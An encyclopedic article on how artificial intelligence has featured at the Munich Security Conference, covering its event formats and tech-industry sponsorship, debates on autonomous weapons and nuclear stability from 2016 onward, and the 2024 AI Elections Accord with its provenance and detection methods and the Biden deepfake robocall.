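# Artificial intelligence at the Munich Security Conference

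## How does AI get onto the programme of the Munich Security Conference?

The Munich Security Conference (MSC) is a yearly meeting on international security policy, held over a weekend in February at the Hotel Bayerischer Hof in Munich, Germany. Heads of government, ministers, military officers, company executives and researchers attend by invitation. A private foundation runs the conference with money from companies, philanthropies and governments.

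Artificial intelligence (AI) can come up at the Munich Security Conference in different ways. The organisers may schedule a panel on it, a minister may raise it in a speech about something else, an outside organisation may apply to host an event, or a company may book a room nearby. A press release can describe any of these as having happened "at Munich".

### History and size

Ewald-Heinrich von Kleist, a publisher and former Wehrmacht officer who had belonged to the resistance against Hitler, launched the conference in the autumn of 1963 as the Internationale Wehrkunde-Begegnung, roughly "international defence studies meeting". According to the Austrian Parliament's background dossier *Die Münchner Sicherheitskonferenz* (2026), the early meetings drew a few dozen people from a handful of countries, mostly NATO allies, to discuss the alliance and armaments. The guest list and the organisers'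 definition of security both widened after the Cold War, and the definition now includes economic, environmental, social and technological matters. Under the older definition, AI would probably have been discussed mainly in relation to weapons.

The chair sets the themes and decides whom to invite. Wolfgang Ischinger, a former German ambassador to the United States, held the post from 2008 to 2022 and returned as interim chair in 2025, after Christoph Heusgen's term. Jens Stoltenberg, the former NATO secretary general, and the diplomat Helga Maria Schmid are due to take over as co-chairs starting with the 2027 conference. Benedikt Franke, the chief executive, runs the organisation day to day with a staff of more than 100.

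For 2025, the Munich Security Conference (2025) counted 124 countries, 56 heads of state and government, 57 foreign ministers, 32 defence ministers and 95 "leading CEOs", along with more than 220 side events hosted by other organisations. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Munich Security Conference 2026* (2026) lists over 1,000 participants, more than 115 countries, about 60 heads of state and government and at least 270 side events. *Munich Security Conference Chair* (2026), from UNRIC, a United Nations information centre, gives a figure of around 120 countries. The Austrian dossier, published two days before the opening, lists about 200 *official* side events. Unofficial events may account for part of the gap between 200 and 270, though neither source explains its count.

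The MSC's own main programme is much smaller, with about sixty sessions in 2024, so others run most of the events in Munich that weekend.

### Who chooses the speakers, and who may quote them

The MSC picks the topics and speakers for the main stage, the part of the conference that television viewers see, and invited participants fill the hall. Reporters mostly watch from a media centre a few minutes' walk away. According to the Munich Security Conference's *Press Information* for 2025, the main hall had no room for them, though photographers could enter for the first five minutes of selected sessions. Speeches and panels are broadcast live with translation, so everything said on this stage is on the record. In 2026, the organisers put global competition over AI on the first day's main programme.

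Townhalls are also part of the main programme, but audience questions drive the discussion. The Munich Security Conference's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) describes them as public, on-the-record sessions with 60 to 90 participants. In 2025, up to ten journalists could attend each townhall on a first-come basis.

Roundtables are closed meetings where a small group invited by the MSC discusses one policy problem. The annual report gives the group's size as 15 to 30 people, while *Technology*, the MSC's web page on its technology work, gives it as up to 35. The discussion is either off the record or under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. At a roundtable on AI regulation in Brussels in October 2024, more than 30 people from government, the technology industry and think tanks discussed how the European Union could regulate new technologies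 for the sake of security and still remain competitive. The organisers published the questions but not who argued for what, so the public cannot tell whether, for example, a company pressed for lighter rules or an official for stricter ones.

The Munich Security Conference uses the word "conversation" for two kinds of event, so readers cannot tell from the label alone whether the speaker may be quoted. Its technology page defines an MSC Conversation as a small, confidential meeting of up to 40 people with one prominent speaker, usually held under the Chatham House rule and only sometimes open to the public. The annual report lists conversations during the February weekend alongside townhalls, as public exchanges with 60 to 90 participants.

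In *Side Events at the MSC 2026*, the Munich Security Conference (MSC) invited think tanks, government bodies, civil society groups and businesses to apply by 26 October 2025 to host official side events. The organisers first judge the quality of the proposal, which needs a clear theme and guiding questions, and then its fit with the overall agenda. They want plenty of interaction and favour hosts with a record in the subject. Technology is one of the five themes they ask for. Past formats include roundtables, working breakfasts and tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined crisis. The MSC chooses which events to accept, but the host proposes the topic and sends out the invitations, including those to journalists, so how much the public learns depends largely on the host.

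The conference also has a fringe of events that the MSC does not select at all. Aspen Institute Germany, a think tank, ran both official and unofficial side events in 2026. The news outlet Politico put on 22 sessions in 2025 in its own "Politico Pub", inside the Rosewood hotel. A local non-profit association organises the separate Munich Cyber Security Conference, which meets around the corner just before the main event. *The New York Times* held a debate in 2026 on whether democracies or authoritarian states are better placed to win the AI race, according to *Key Engagements at the 62nd Annual Munich Security Conference* by Silverado, a Washington think tank whose co-founder took part. Silverado also gave a reception for ambassadors, senators, foreign ministers and business leaders.

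These differences matter a good deal for AI, because companies are active hosts. *Munich Security Conference 2024*, by Lukas Baake, lists a Google event titled "The Age of AI". A government minister who speaks about AI on the main stage answers to a worldwide audience on a subject the organisers chose, while at a company's event the company frames the question and chooses the guests. The German foreign ministry also held side events on AI in 2026, so not all of them are promotional, and a minister's remarks there carry the same authority as anywhere else. But a report that "Munich" discussed an AI proposal means little unless the reader knows who hosted the discussion.

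### No communiqué

Participants do not negotiate or adopt a closing statement, and nothing they say in Munich binds their governments. The Austrian Parliament sees this as an advantage because delegations need not spend the weekend negotiating wording.

It also makes the conference hard to evaluate. In The Record's *The ‘Munich Spirit’*, written before the 2024 meeting, the reporter Alexander Martin observed that the value of the talks is difficult to assess without a final declaration. Martin thought it unlikely that anyone would leave with a new direction for their country, but added that talks can have worth that nobody can measure. (The Record belongs to the security company Recorded Future, which was itself an MSC supporter in 2024. It is not a complete outsider, though this is hardly a flattering verdict.)

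Any effect on AI policy has to come by less formal means, of which speeches are the most visible. More than 1,500 accredited journalists covered the 2025 conference, so a speaker can quickly reach a very large audience with a claim about AI. But competition for that audience is fierce. In 2025, the media gave the most coverage to US Vice President JD Vance's speech, in which he argued that the greatest threat to Europe came from within.

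Private meetings are harder to trace. The MSC counted about 2,600 official bilateral meetings in 2025, and The Record noted that some of the most important conversations, particularly those between defence organisations and intelligence agencies, never appear on the public agenda. Officials have quite possibly settled questions about military AI in such meetings, but nobody can credit the conference with this unless someone who was there discloses it.

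Announcements are the easiest route to trace. At the 2024 conference, technology companies launched the AI Elections Accord, a set of promises about deceptive AI content. In 2026, sixteen companies launched the Trusted Tech Alliance on the margins of the conference, with shared commitments on transparency, security and data protection. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found the launch reassuring at a time of unclear regulation. The companies could have made either announcement on another day, but in Munich ministers and the world's press were nearby. Governments have used the conference in much the same way. In 2011 the United States and Russia exchanged the ratification documents of the New START nuclear arms treaty there, after negotiating it elsewhere.

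### The Technology Program and the Security Innovation Board

The MSC divides its year-round work into five programmes: defence, global order, human security, sustainability and technology. The Technology Program's stated aim is to further discussion of how to regulate and use technology, in the hope that countries will cooperate more and that security will become more inclusive. The organisers also have a more competitive motive than this aim suggests. They regard the ability to gather data and adopt key technologies as decisive in the contest between democracies and autocracies, and they worry about the speed of change. The problems they list for policymakers include trustworthy information, the protection of digital infrastructure, semiconductor supply, new arms races and common standards for cyberspace. AI bears on nearly all of these, so the topic that brings it onto the conference programme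 can change from year to year, for example from disinformation to industrial rivalry.

The programme consists of panels at the main conference, side events, roundtables, publications and a few standing initiatives. The Munich Security Conference lists the Charter of Trust, a cybersecurity pledge by companies, and the Security Innovation Board among these initiatives.

The MSC set up the board in 2021 to bring together people from technology and defence policy. Its broad stated purpose is to help "bridge the worlds of technology, politics, and security". The conference's 2022 agenda listed Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, as a board member. The speaker list of the conference's *MSC Innovation Night 2023* names Christian Bruch, chief executive of Siemens Energy, as co-chair and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, as a member. The chief technology officer of the arms maker Lockheed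 Martin has also been a member. The MSC still counted the board among its five initiatives in 2024. IE University's *Discussing Deep Tech for Defense in Europe* (2025) lists the technology investor André Loesekrug-Pietri as a board member at a 2025 discussion in Munich.

That discussion suggests the kind of people the board's members meet. IBM, the satellite firm Planet Labs, the consultancy Accenture and the investment firm Sequoia Capital took part, alongside a senior NATO official responsible for innovation. The 2023 Innovation Night had a similar mix of speakers, including two from the Boston Consulting Group, a NATO commander and Ukraine's digital minister. A seat on the board gives an executive a title within the conference and regular contact with officials. The board's public description does not give it the power to decide what the main stage discusses about AI, but whether it has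 ever done so is unclear.

### Sponsors

The conference had an income of €20.1 million in its 2023/24 financial year, more than double the €9.5 million of 2019/20. According to its annual report, 79% came from private companies, 11% from foundations and 9% from governments. The technology industry gave 40% of the corporate money, or about €6.4 million, which is a little under a third of all income. Finance and services gave 26% of the corporate money, and the defence industry gave 16%.

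The list of supporters for 2024 includes Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Palantir, as well as Helsing, a German company that makes AI for the military. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it. In its dossier for 2026, the Austrian Parliament names Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir among the main sponsors. Some firms also help in kind. YouTube, which Google owns, is the MSC's partner in a studio where video creators interview conference guests.

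Technology companies are much scarcer on the bodies that govern the foundation. The Foundation Council, which takes the main decisions, had members from politics, diplomacy and German business in 2024, including an executive of the carmaker Porsche. The Advisory Council included senior figures from Siemens Energy, Allianz and Deutsche Bank. No executive of Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Palantir is listed as a member of either council or of the Board of Trustees. The MSC Foundation (2021) invites anyone who gives more than €1 million to its endowment to join the trustees, who advise on strategy and future activities. In 2024 the trustees included the heads of the energy company EnBW and the arms manufacturer KMW+Nexter.

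Critics have long objected to the influence of private funders. According to the Austrian dossier, Ischinger at one point had the rights to the conference's name registered to himself, and the German government lost influence as private money came in. The foundation, set up in 2018, gave the government more weight again. The dossier also says the interests of partners and participants limit the chair's control over the agenda. This is weak evidence about AI sessions, because it comes from an encyclopedia entry that the dossier dates to 2011 and concerns the agenda in general.

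The MSC maintains that sponsors have no say over the programme's content. As a safeguard, its *Partners and Sponsors* caps each supporter's contribution at 8% of the total budget. The cap protects the conference from dependence on any one company, although a company giving the full 8% could nearly match the governments' combined 9%. It offers less protection against dependence on an industry. Several technology firms, each under the cap, together gave more than three times as much as all the governments, and their interests overlap on many questions of AI regulation.

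Sponsors could benefit even without a veto, because they can apply for side events like anyone else and the organisers have reason to keep them content. This does not prove that AI reached the main stage because of money. The annual accounts break down contributions by industry but not by company, and governments had their own reasons to want AI discussed.

The organisers justify inviting companies on the grounds that companies now build the technology. In a statement for the MSC Frontier Tech Hub, an invitation-only event with the Munich start-up centre UnternehmerTUM, Franke argued that security technology used to flow from government programmes to the market, but "today it increasingly flows the other way", and that Europe's difficulty is adopting inventions fast enough. For AI the premise is hard to dispute, since private firms develop the leading systems and armed forces buy from them.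 This supports inviting the firms and questioning them in public, which does not require taking their money. The organisers justify the funding more simply, writing that the conference could not do its work without its private and public partners.

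## What was said about AI in Munich from 2016 to 2023?

In February 2016 the conference held a late-night session called "The Future of Warfare: Race with the Machines". David Ignatius of *The Washington Post* described it in a syndicated column, which HeraldNet published as *Worrying future of cyber weapons and security*. The session's premise was that every future war would be partly a cyber war, and that new weapons would combine advances in hardware, software and biology. Espen Barth Eide, a former foreign minister of Norway, imagined a device that used satellite navigation, facial recognition and AI to hunt down a particular person. Kenneth Roth, the head of Human Rights Watch, said military planners might want such machines because they would not get tired or frightened, and their judgement would be consistent, though merciless.

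Roth was talking about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. James Stavridis, a retired US admiral and former NATO commander, expected them to spread whether or not people approved of them. "The genie will come out of the bottle," he said, adding that warfare had always involved invention and adjustment. The column gives the example of submarines, which many people had considered unethical a century earlier. Navies kept their submarines, but moral disapproval does sometimes lead to a ban, as with chemical weapons, which most governments have since outlawed.

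At a dinner that weekend given by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, speakers expected hackers to alter data in hospitals, markets and power grids through billions of badly protected chips. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, sat on a panel of intelligence chiefs in Munich. Earlier that week he had warned Congress that enemies would be able to deceive weapons containing AI in ways that are hard to foresee.

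Diplomats in Geneva were already discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. They had held three informal meetings of experts by October 2016, according to *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer, 2016). More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter warning of an arms race.

### The public event of 2018

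On 15 February 2018, the day before the main conference began, the organisers held a public event on AI and modern conflict. The fullest account is *Munich Security Conference* (2018) by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on autonomous weapons and had a speaker on the panel.

A humanoid show robot named Sophia opened the event and introduced the panellists. Wolfgang Ischinger, the conference chair, and the moderator, David Sanger of *The New York Times*, asked it predetermined questions, and it gave scripted answers. In them, it asked why the mostly young audience had not come in lederhosen, complimented the general's uniform and said it was not a killer robot. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, reluctantly shared the stage with it. Wareham (2018) objected that its makers had designed it to give a false impression of intelligence, and that humanoid figures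 lead people to confuse science fiction with actual trends. Her complaint seems fair, since these weapons are much more likely to be small drones than humanoid robots.

Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, was one of the four human panelists. He told Euronews that military robots might make the whole world less stable, and proposed a binding treaty to ban the production and use of autonomous weapons. On the panel, he warned of swarms of robots attacking a country and pointed out that robots "don't get tired, they don't get bored". Two years earlier, Roth had listed much the same qualities as attractive to military planners.

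On the panel, Kersti Kaljulaid, the president of Estonia, worried that governments had shown very little ability to agree on rules for new technology, even for cyberattacks, which Estonia had suffered on a large scale. She did not directly address autonomous weapons there, but at a later Munich session she suggested that the UN General Assembly vote on "banning artificial intelligence for military purposes". Taken literally, such a ban would forbid far more than autonomous weapons, including military software that schedules repairs or translates documents.

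Reporters picked up a remark by Lieutenant General Ludwig Leinhos, the head of Germany's cyber command, that Germany had "no intention of procuring" autonomous weapons. The Next Web's *Good news for humanity* (2018) wrongly announced that Germany had joined the 22 countries already on the campaign's list. The campaign declined to add Germany because a government can decide not to buy a weapon without working for a treaty against it. Digital Watch's *Germany not to acquire autonomous weapons* recorded that Leinhos had also said Germany must prepare to defend itself against other countries' autonomous weapons.

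The campaign also had reason to be cautious because nobody knew exactly what Germany meant by a fully autonomous weapon, or how much human control the country would require. *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces* (2018), a paper from Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy, shows why the definition matters. If a weapon counts as fully autonomous whenever its software can find, track and attack a target without human supervision, some existing systems already qualify. A government with a narrower definition can renounce "killer robots" without giving up any weapons it already has.

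### The arguments over a ban

Wareham's central argument is that the decision to kill calls for human judgement, because machines lack the necessary compassion and experience and no technical improvement will change that. It follows that using an autonomous weapon would be wrong even if it killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Many people share this intuition, but the argument will not persuade someone who cares mainly about the number of civilian deaths, because it is meant to hold whatever that number is.

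Müller, a researcher at Facing Finance (a member group of the campaign), adds the problem of accountability in *Is influence of artificial intelligence on modern security far greater than we think?*, written after the event. Nobody can hold an algorithm responsible for a massacre. A court could turn to the state, the programmer or the commander instead, but Müller doubts that this would mean much if none of them understood why the system had attacked. One possible answer is for the law to make commanders liable for choosing to use a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. Someone could then be held responsible, although this might be harsh on an officer whose superiors supplied the weapon and vouched for it.

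Müller's other arguments concern consequences. Leaders may go to war more readily when they risk fewer of their own soldiers. Warlords and terrorists could build small armed drones from ordinary parts. An autonomous weapon would follow a falsified GPS position, whereas a human operator might notice the error. Machines that react faster than people can supervise them could escalate a crisis before anyone intervenes. The points about ordinary parts and reduced risk to soldiers apply almost as well to remotely piloted drones, which the ban would not cover. The danger of rapid escalation is much more specific to autonomy and is close to what Rasmussen had in mind.

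No panellist in 2018 appears to have defended autonomous weapons, so the audience did not hear the military case for them. *Autonomous weapons, AI are future of defence but require ethical debate*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gives three reasons why armed forces want autonomy. Computers decide faster than people when there is a lot of information to process. A weapon that needs no radio link is harder to find than a remotely piloted drone, whose link an enemy can detect. Autonomy also makes swarms possible. Soldiers disagree about autonomous weapons, however. MIT Technology Review, summarising the coverage from Munich, quoted the German analyst Marcel Dickow on a "rift running through essentially every military".

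Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, expressed a different view at another session of the 2018 conference. According to Defense News (2018), Schmidt put the "movie-inspired death scenarios" one to two decades away and insisted that humans would always remain in charge of AI. But he also said that the technology made too many errors for life-critical decisions and should not be in charge of command and control. Schmidt did not endorse a legal ban, although this warning sounds like support for the campaign, and an objection based on errors weakens as the errors become rarer. By February 2026, Schmidt was telling a Munich audience that AI would be the "targeting base" of every successful war, according to The Sociable's *Algorithmic warfare is the future, will lead to enormous number of cyberattacks* (2026).

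The most practical reply to the campaign came from Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who took part in talks on military AI in Munich in 2020. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), Fu argued that governments would struggle to agree on a total ban and that armed forces would adopt AI while negotiations dragged on. Fu preferred to hold AI weapons to the existing laws of war. The campaign responds to such proposals by arguing that codes of conduct and statements of intent cannot replace new law.

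Fu has been right so far, at least about the timetable. About 90 countries were taking part in the Geneva talks in 2018, and the talks had not produced a treaty by the end of 2025. The General Assembly held the sort of vote Kaljulaid wanted in December 2023, but the resolution requested a report on governments' views and did not ban anything.

### The Charter of Trust

On 16 February 2018, the day after Sophia's appearance, companies at the conference launched the Charter of Trust, a cybersecurity pledge initiated by Siemens. Sailer, writing for Deutsche Telekom, listed the other signatories as Airbus, Allianz, Daimler, IBM, the chipmaker NXP, the testing company SGS, Deutsche Telekom and the Munich Security Conference. Canada's foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, welcomed the charter, and a European commissioner witnessed the signing. Six years later, technology companies also launched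 the AI Elections Accord at the conference.

The charter names ten areas for action by companies and governments. It says governments should have a dedicated ministry for cybersecurity and companies should have a chief information security officer. It also says manufacturers should build in security from the start and trade agreements should include cybersecurity rules. The charter touches on AI where it calls for mandatory certification by independent bodies, especially for dangerous products such as autonomous vehicles and robots that work beside people.

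Companies do not often ask for binding rules, though large firms with security departments can probably meet them more easily than smaller competitors can. The conference's decision to sign was also unusual. It normally hosts discussions without taking a position, but Ischinger said that it wanted to advance the topic and "help define its content".

Siemens' *Charter of Trust* lists 16 members by 2019. It also lists a February 2019 press release on binding cybersecurity requirements for Siemens' suppliers, so at least one signatory turned part of the pledge into contract terms. A year later the charter had 17 members, according to Infineon's *Charter of Trust partners decide on further measures for more cybersecurity*. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and growing membership is not evidence that products became safer.

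### Nuclear deterrence and China in 2020

There is little record of what was said about AI in 2019. The public event that year was about weapons in space, and none of the side events highlighted in the Munich Security Conference's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) was about AI. However, the Munich Security Report, the conference's yearly publication on its themes, treated AI as a major security challenge, alongside organised crime and a revived arms race.

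In 2020 AI came up in at least three places. One was a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Stability", hosted by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and chaired by Sibylle Bauer and the institute's director, Dan Smith. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first. It depends on each side believing that the other could still retaliate after an attack.

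AI could weaken that belief. If software became good enough to find mobile missile launchers in satellite images and sensor data, a country that relies on hiding its launchers would have to fear losing them in a surprise attack. In a crisis, it might fire early or hand more of the decision to automated systems. The fear alone could cause this, even if the software did not work very well. Faulty or corrupted data could also produce a false alarm, and fast systems would leave leaders less time to check it.

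According to SIPRI, weaker nuclear states could use AI to make up for their disadvantages, while stronger ones might use it to reinforce their dominance and act more provocatively. But SIPRI also said AI could increase transparency and lower the risk of accidental nuclear use. SIPRI did not say in its short summary which effect the participants thought would prevail. That probably depends on how AI is used, since software that detects false alarms lowers the risk of nuclear use, while software that hunts for submarines raises it.

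A day before the main AI session, Chinese and American scholars met in Munich for the second round of an unofficial dialogue on AI and security. Fu led the Chinese side for a centre at Tsinghua University, and John Allen, a retired US general, led the American side for the Brookings Institution. According to Huang (2020), in *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich*, they discussed which targets AI weapons should never attack and which data nobody should use to train them. The Chinese experts proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, to clarify where humans must stay involved. After three rounds, both teams agreed that AI weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight. Fu and Allen stressed that these were the experts' views and not necessarily their governments'.

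The participants kept the findings confidential until that December, so nobody attending the conference could have learned of them from the programme. The dialogue had begun in Beijing, and Munich was a convenient place to meet. China Daily reported that it had reached eleven rounds by January 2025, with the next planned alongside that year's Munich conference.

A US government commission on AI and national security hosted the public session, a townhall on 15 February. Fu and the commission's chairman, Schmidt, were the two main speakers, and Kaljulaid moderated, according to the Munich Security Conference's *Townhall on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

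Weapons took up only part of the hour. *China And US Should Join Hands In AI Governance* (2020), published by Fu's centre, CISS, also reports a long exchange on jobs and privacy. Schmidt recommended education and training for workers whose jobs AI might replace. Fu said that AI changes faster than lawmakers can agree on rules, but that rules made too early can hold the technology back. Someone in the audience asked whether Chinese and Western values would lead to different uses of AI. Fu replied that ordinary people in China also value privacy and human rights, though the two sides may describe and interpret these values differently. Allen argued for military uses, saying that AI could reduce casualties and help commanders make decisions, provided that humans kept effective control. The account contains hardly any open disagreement, but Fu's centre had an interest in presenting the two countries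 as natural partners.

The Munich Security Conference's *Agenda* (2020) lists the townhall in a side hall. During the same hour, the German defence minister and then Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, spoke in the main hall. Technology executives spoke on the main stage that afternoon, but on other subjects. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook talked about social media and democracy, and Brad Smith of Microsoft about the politics of big data.

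### AI's place on the programme in 2022 and 2023

Two years later, AI was no more prominent on the agenda. The Munich Security Conference (2022) scheduled a conversation "on the Future of AI" for 10 p.m. on the Saturday, in a rooftop lounge. Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, attended in person, and Schmidt joined by video. Politicians in the main hall discussed the future of military interventions at the same time.

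The main stage that weekend had panels on climate action and the pandemic, and an appearance by Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, days before Russia's full-scale invasion. The organisers understandably gave Ukraine priority, but other technology topics also had better slots than AI. A second stage hosted afternoon or early-evening sessions on technological competition, disinformation and national cryptocurrencies, the last with Sam Bankman-Fried of the crypto exchange FTX. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, discussed data and democracy on Sunday morning.

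The late hour is only a rough sign of AI's priority, since arms control also had a 10 p.m. session that year, in the main hall, and speakers may have raised AI in sessions on other topics. Still, the AI conversation was about as late as the 2016 session "Race with the Machines".

Less information is available for 2023. On 16 February the conference and the German armed forces' Cyber Innovation Hub held an Innovation Night, the sixth in a yearly series on technology and security. The conference recommended that guests read a paper on how ready armed forces were to innovate. The conference's announcement does not mention AI, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three months before.

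## What did the 2024 accord on AI and elections promise, and was it kept?

On 16 February 2024, the first day of the conference, 20 technology companies announced the AI Elections Accord, a voluntary pledge to act against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Most of them later reported doing some of what they had promised. But they had not agreed on a measure of success or an outside audit, so the public can only partly judge whether they kept the pledge.

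In Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024), the company's president, Brad Smith, said that by late 2023 people in many capitals were worrying about deepfakes. These are audio, video or images made or altered with AI that convincingly show something that did not happen. He said few companies were working on the problem together, and the elections were approaching. Microsoft staff had spent less than $20 on computing to make realistic videos of Smith giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, which he barely speaks.

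The companies brought a prepared text to Munich, where executives from eight of them presented it. Only companies made commitments. The Munich Security Conference (2024) published approving statements from the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, and the US senator Mark Warner. Věra Jourová of the European Commission also welcomed the pledge, but said the Commission would "insist on full compliance with all the laws". GZERO Media's *Munich 2024* (2024) announced a panel on AI and elections for the next day, with Smith, Kersti Kaljulaid and Eva Maydell among the speakers. Maydell feared that people would soon be unable to tell fact from deepfake, according to GZERO Media's *AI vs. truth* (2024).

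The first signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, TikTok, the voice-cloning firm ElevenLabs and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The social network X also signed, which was a surprise because its owner, Elon Musk, had sharply cut its moderation teams. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024), an Associated Press report, noted that Midjourney, a popular image generator, did not sign. The Munich Security Conference's later list of 27 signatories has seven more names, including GitHub, LG AI Research and the detection service TrueMedia. Musk's AI company, xAI, is not on the list.

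### What the text covers

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines deceptive AI election content as convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that either falsify the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other "key stakeholders", or give voters false information about when, where and how they can vote.

The accord's definition does not cover written text. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to try to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets, under the names of seven invented reporters (recounted in Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The accord would not have applied to those stories even in 2024. It arguably would not have applied to a fake photograph of an unknown person stuffing ballots into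 a drop box either, since the photograph shows no candidate or official and gives no false information about how to vote.

The companies also left out models and demonstrations meant for research or mainly for business customers, saying these carry different risks. The accord covered large public platforms and openly released models.

The text lists seven goals: prevention, provenance, detection, response, evaluation, public awareness and resilience. Eight steps follow, which the companies promised to take "through 2024":

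- develop technology to identify AI-made content or certify authentic content
- assess their models for the risk of election fakes
- seek to detect fakes on their platforms
- seek to deal appropriately with the fakes they detect
- share good practice and explore ways to share tools and technical signals
- tell the public how they handle such content
- keep talking to civil society groups and academics
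- support public education

None of the steps clearly matches the evaluation goal, which was to learn together from the outcomes. This omission proved serious because nobody was responsible for checking whether the other measures worked.

The accord's wording makes most of the steps hard to check. The companies promised to be "working toward" machine-readable labels and "seeking to" detect fakes. A company that looks for fakes and misses nearly all of them has still kept the second promise, and an outsider would need its internal records to show that it had not tried. The duty to respond applies only to fakes the company detects, so a platform with poor detection has less to do. The suggested responses include publishing policies and adding context but not removal, although Microsoft separately promised to remove such content from LinkedIn and its gaming network.

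### Metadata, watermarks and classifiers

Much of the accord depends on provenance signals, which show where a file came from or that AI made it. One kind is signed metadata, and many signatories use a standard for it called C2PA. The software that creates an image writes a record of the tool, the date and any use of AI. It then calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the image, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Another program can later recalculate the hash and check the signature with the matching public key.

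This makes a record hard to forge but easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the record, and Microsoft acknowledged that bad actors can strip the data out. Many genuine photographs also have no record, so a viewer can conclude very little from a missing one.

A watermark is part of the content itself. The generator slightly changes the pixels or sound in a pattern that people do not notice but a detector can find. The watermark can therefore survive a screenshot, though heavy editing may weaken or erase it. A detector has to know the pattern. Amazon's checking tool worked only on images from its own Titan model, according to company evaluations by the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute in New York. Experts quoted by CyberScoop in 2024 considered watermarking immature and easy to bypass.

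Both methods need the cooperation of whoever runs the generator. A person who downloads an open model can often switch the labelling off.

Classifiers don't need that cooperation. They are models trained on real and AI-made examples to estimate whether a new file is real or AI-made. They make mistakes in both directions and tend to do worse on generators they have not seen. When fakes are rare, most of even a good classifier's warnings can be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 videos are fake and a classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 95 fakes but also flags 495 genuine videos, so more than four in five of its warnings are wrong. Adobe told Warner that it did not yet consider detection tools accurate enough to use.

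Microsoft proposed combining metadata with watermarks and storing a fingerprint of each image in a database, so that a copy stripped of its metadata could be matched to its record. That would help with careless copying. The signatories conceded in the accord that no combination of these techniques can fully solve the problem.

### The Biden robocall

Fake phone calls made the month before the signing are a good test of the accord. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters received a recorded message that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to "save your vote for the November election".

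The US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, found in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) that the political consultant Steve Kramer wrote the script and arranged for an acquaintance to be paid $150 to produce the audio with ElevenLabs' software. Kramer chose the number of a former state party chair, who was running a pro-Biden campaign, as the caller ID. He had asked for about 25,000 calls, which may be why some accounts give that figure, but the calling company placed 9,581. The calls went through a firm called Life Corp. to Lingo Telecom, which put them on the network. Lingo labelled them as legitimate although the number was false, according to Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024).

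The recording fits the definition well because it was convincing AI-generated audio that faked a candidate's voice. But ElevenLabs was the only signatory that could have stopped it, by refusing to clone Biden's voice. The company later told Warner that it had a safeguard against cloning the voices of active candidates. Once the recording existed, the accord offered almost no protection, because its promises on detection and response concerned online platforms and none of the companies that carried the calls had signed. A voter on the phone cannot read metadata or check for a watermark. Technical analysis did help afterwards, when the security firm Pindrop traced the voice to ElevenLabs' system. Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls* reports that ElevenLabs closed the account of the person who made the recording.

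The law went further than the accord, though unevenly. On 8 February 2024, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on artificial voices in robocalls apply to AI voices. It fined Kramer $6 million, but for the false caller ID, which would also have been illegal with a human impersonator. Lingo settled for $1 million (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, even though he had admitted arranging the calls (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

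### What the companies reported

About half of the signatories described their work up to September 2024 in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024). OpenAI had begun adding C2PA metadata to images from its DALL·E 3 model. TikTok had started reading this metadata and labelling images that carry it. Microsoft had trained more than 4,700 people in 23 countries. Meta had been labelling images from other companies' generators since May. But it was then moving the label on content that was only edited with AI into a menu, where fewer people would presumably see it.

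Some of the other entries have little to do with the accord. LG AI Research described a chatbot for the LG Group's own employees, which the accord doesn't cover because it is a business tool and because it writes text. Nota mentioned the television stations and newspapers that had become its customers. No company said how many election fakes it had found, removed or missed.

Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and had publicly supported the accord, wrote to the signatories in May 2024 to ask for specifics. *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024) lists 20 replies. Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota did not answer. Warner found clear policies against misuse but a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in enforcing them. Few companies gave people a clear way to report being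 impersonated. The industry also had no robust, standard system for sharing information about fakes, and fewer than 100 days remained before the US election to build one.

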